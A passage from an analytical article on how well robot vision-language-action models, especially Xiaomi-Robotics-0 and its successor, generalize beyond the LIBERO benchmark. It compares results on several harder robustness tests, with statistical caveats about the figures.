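| Lighting | 1,142 | 94.5 | 96.8 |
| Background | 1,076 | 90.4 | 95.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 89.0 | 86.0 |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 75.9 | 86.5 |
| Arm's starting pose | 1,550 | 55.6 | 75.1 |
| Camera view | 1,599 | 40.2 | 70.6 |

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest of the six models on ordinary LIBERO. Across the six changes to the tests other than wording, it averaged 73.9% and came fifth, while π0.5 came first with 85.3%. Changes to the camera and starting pose account for more than two thirds of the points Xiaomi-Robotics-0 lost.

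Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. New lighting changes the colours in the image but not where objects appear in it. When the camera moves, the same spot in the image corresponds to a different spot on the table. A model trained only on demonstrations from one fixed viewpoint can do very well on LIBERO without learning to correct for camera movement.

Luck can't account for the gap between the two models on camera changes. Counting only one of the three runs, since they repeat the same tasks, the standard error of the gap is

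$$\sqrt{\frac{0.402 \times 0.598}{1599} + \frac{0.706 \times 0.294}{1599}} = 1.7\%$$

and the gap of 30.4 points is about 18 times that. A set-up error is possible, because Wang and colleagues still mark Xiaomi's results as pending verification. But the same installation scored 98.1% on ordinary LIBERO, so any error would have to do almost no harm until the camera moved.

It's less clear whether the weakness comes from Xiaomi's pre-training or from its post-training on LIBERO. A different post-training recipe, such as one that randomly shifts and crops the training images, might remove much of it. Until somebody tries this, the result applies to the released LIBERO checkpoint, not to every model that could be built on the pre-trained one. Users who place the camera slightly differently may need new demonstrations.

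Other models also score nearly full marks on LIBERO and lower on LIBERO-Plus. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% and 82.5%, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% and 87.8%. Xiaomi's comparable LIBERO-Plus total is about 74.5% when its seven results are weighted by number of tasks. Small differences between these totals deserve some caution because the test instructions can vary. *SimpleMemVLA* notes that the official instructions for the non-language changes end in a leftover label such as "table 1", and a laboratory that removes the labels runs a slightly different test.

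### The same task in other words

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 did better than π0.5 when only the instruction changed. Wang and colleagues also used LIBERO-Para, a set of 4,092 reworded instructions. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 870 of them reword the action, 259 reword the object, and 2,963 reword both. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 succeeded in 75.7% of episodes, the second-highest rate among the six models, compared with 71.3% for π0.5.

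That is 22 points below its score on ordinary LIBERO, whereas the rewordings in LIBERO-Plus lower it by only 9. The two tests also rank the six models differently, so no single figure measures how well a model handles new wording. At a guess, the robot would fail between one time in ten and one time in four when a user phrases a familiar LIBERO task in their own words.

If each scene has only one task, a model can pass a rewording test without understanding the instruction, just as it can on ordinary LIBERO. Ruling this out requires testing the model on a different task in a familiar scene.

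### A different task in a familiar scene

*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) lists LIBERO-PRO's four kinds of change as object, position, semantic and task. Task and position turn out to matter most. *Harness VLA* (2026) explains that the task setting changes the instruction to name another valid object or goal in the scene, while the position setting keeps the instruction but swaps the objects' places.

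π0.5 almost always failed when the task changed, as Tang and colleagues report. They also give its success rate with swapped positions, 20.8%, and with the other two kinds of change, about 96% each. X-VLA has a similar profile. *RageVLA* (2026) lists it at 88% for changed looks and wording, but 4% for moved objects and changed tasks.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that scores above 90% on LIBERO largely reflect "rote memorization". Most of the evidence fits that conclusion, but the Goal suite is a partial exception. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a model has to use the instruction to choose between them, and π0.5 succeeds in 98% of ordinary Goal episodes. When the instruction asks for something outside those ten tasks, its success rate is 2%, according to *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026). The model seems to use the instruction to select a movement it was trained on, but it seems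 unable to combine familiar parts into a new one.

*Video Prediction Policy 2* reports an average of 45.0% for its own model over the task and position settings, against 11.0% for π0.5, so the failure isn't inevitable. But its model still succeeded in only 20% of the two-part tasks with swapped positions.

None of these LIBERO-PRO results include Xiaomi-Robotics-0. Its LIBERO post-training was similar to π0.5's, and it did worse than π0.5 when LIBERO-Plus rearranged the objects, so it would most likely score very low on changed tasks. Running the test on the released weights would take little compute, and we would learn more about the model from it than from another run of ordinary LIBERO.

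### Several changes at once

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO mostly change one thing at a time, but in a new kitchen many things differ at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LIBERO-X*, built a test with five levels, each adding a difficulty to the ones before: small shifts in position, larger shifts, rearranged objects, new or confusing objects, and finally reworded instructions. They trained five models on new demonstrations made for the benchmark. The best of them, π0.5, fell from 65.2% at the first level to 36.0% at the third and 18.0% at the fifth. With objects from outside the training data, it scored only 7.2%.

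The low starting point has causes other than poor generalization. The training set has 2,520 demonstrations for 600 tasks, about four per task, compared with around forty in the filtered LIBERO data. Each episode also ends after 1.1 times the average human time, and success rates rose when the LIBERO-X team relaxed that limit. The decline from one level to the next is better evidence of how well the model generalizes than the individual scores are, because the training data and time limit are the same at every level.

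*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with faults that a real robot might have, such as a blocked camera view, wrong position readings and delayed commands. The models scored between 79% and 97% without the faults and between 40% and 63% with them. The blocked view lowered success rates the most, to about a third of normal on average, while delayed commands lowered them to about half. Neither benchmark tested Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

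### New tasks after a little training

For a buyer, it may be enough that a robot can learn a new task from a few hours of recordings, even if it can't do the task at once. Xiaomi demonstrated this kind of learning in April 2026 with earbuds. The robot has to put each earbud into the correct slot, left or right, of a small charging case, which takes precise grasping and placement. Xiaomi's model learned the task from 20 hours of recordings, about a twentieth of what it had for towels.

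If the robot succeeds with each set of earbuds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the lowest value of $p$ that would still produce its three successes in a row at least 5% of the time is

$$p^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.37$$

so the run is compatible with a robot that fails more often than it succeeds. And Xiaomi chose which run to show. The clip proves only that the model can learn a delicate new task from so little data.

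A later comparison, also by Xiaomi, is more informative. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which introduces the company's successor model, uses Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0.5 as baselines on four real tasks that were absent from Xiaomi's own robot data. Each model trained on 36 hours of recordings for all four tasks together and then had ten trials per task. In the table, the first two columns of success rates come from the project page, Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), and the last comes from the paper's description of its results.

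| Task | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | π0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 70% | 30% | Substantially below Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
| Refilling a printer with paper | 70% | 20% | 20% or less |
| Loading laundry into a machine | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Packing a box | 80% | 70% | "Relatively well" |

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate. When Xiaomi gave the new model four times as much data, its score on the printer task fell from 70% to 60%, which is almost certainly chance. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 failed all ten laundry trials, but that is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The laundry task is also unusually far from the model's earlier training, because the robot has to drive around as well as use its arms.

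Still, Xiaomi had good reason to tune its own training method well, and it used the asynchronous post-training that had given Xiaomi-Robotics-0 its best result on the towel task. The comparison suggests that the earbud run was a favourable case and that the model often needs more than about ten hours of data to learn a difficult new task.

### New rooms, with a newer model

Xiaomi tested Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on putting away shoes, packing a bag, organizing a table and tidying a sofa. All four tasks were in the training data, but the rooms and the individual objects were new, and the model had no extra training for them.

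The main change from Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is the data. People collected more than 100,000 hours with handheld grippers in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors, and over 7,200 more hours with robots in real homes. To measure the effect of the amount of data, Xiaomi trained versions of the model on different fractions of a 20,000-hour subset, then gave each the same further training on robot data.

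| Handheld-gripper data in pre-training | Success rate in new rooms |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

These versions have about 5 billion parameters, and one with 10 billion reached 79%. The version without gripper data started directly from Qwen3-VL, the VLM family that Xiaomi-Robotics-0 also builds on. Even after training on robot data from many homes, it completed only about a quarter of its trials and never succeeded with the shoes, so web knowledge alone was not enough for a robot to do well in a new room.

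Xiaomi-Robotics-0 differs from all of these versions in its training data, which included public robot recordings from many places. But up to two fifths of that data came from Lego and towel tasks, and the new results show how much a model gains from variety. That is a reason to doubt that the older model would do well in an unfamiliar home, although Xiaomi hasn't published a trial that tests this directly.

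### Benchmarks with room to improve

Xiaomi also used harder simulations for the newer model. RoboDojo has more than 42 simulated tasks that test five abilities, and Xiaomi lists results for both models. The figures below are success rates in per cent.

| Ability | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | π0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization (changed objects and layouts) | 5.56 | 8.17 | 17.00 |
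| Precision | 4.58 | 5.50 | 18.83 |
| Long tasks | 6.92 | 14.67 | 23.67 |
| Memory | 3.67 | 4.56 | 6.56 |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.17 | 1.67 | 3.58 |
| Average | 4.18 | 6.91 | 13.93 |

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored 98.7% on LIBERO but 4.2% on RoboDojo. Poor generalization does not explain the whole gap, since the model scored no better on precision than on changed objects and layouts. RoboDojo is much harder in every respect. The result for open-ended instructions is the most informative, because the model almost never succeeded there even though its VLM scored well on ERQA.

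RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, separates familiar tasks from new ones more clearly. Sixteen of its 50 test tasks are combinations that don't occur in the training data, such as several known steps in an unfamiliar sequence. Xiaomi lists no RoboCasa365 score for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, but Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 80.2% of attempts at single-step tasks, 57.1% at combinations it had trained on and 32.1% at new combinations. On the new combinations, π0.5 scored 1.2% and the best of the other models scored 14.9%.
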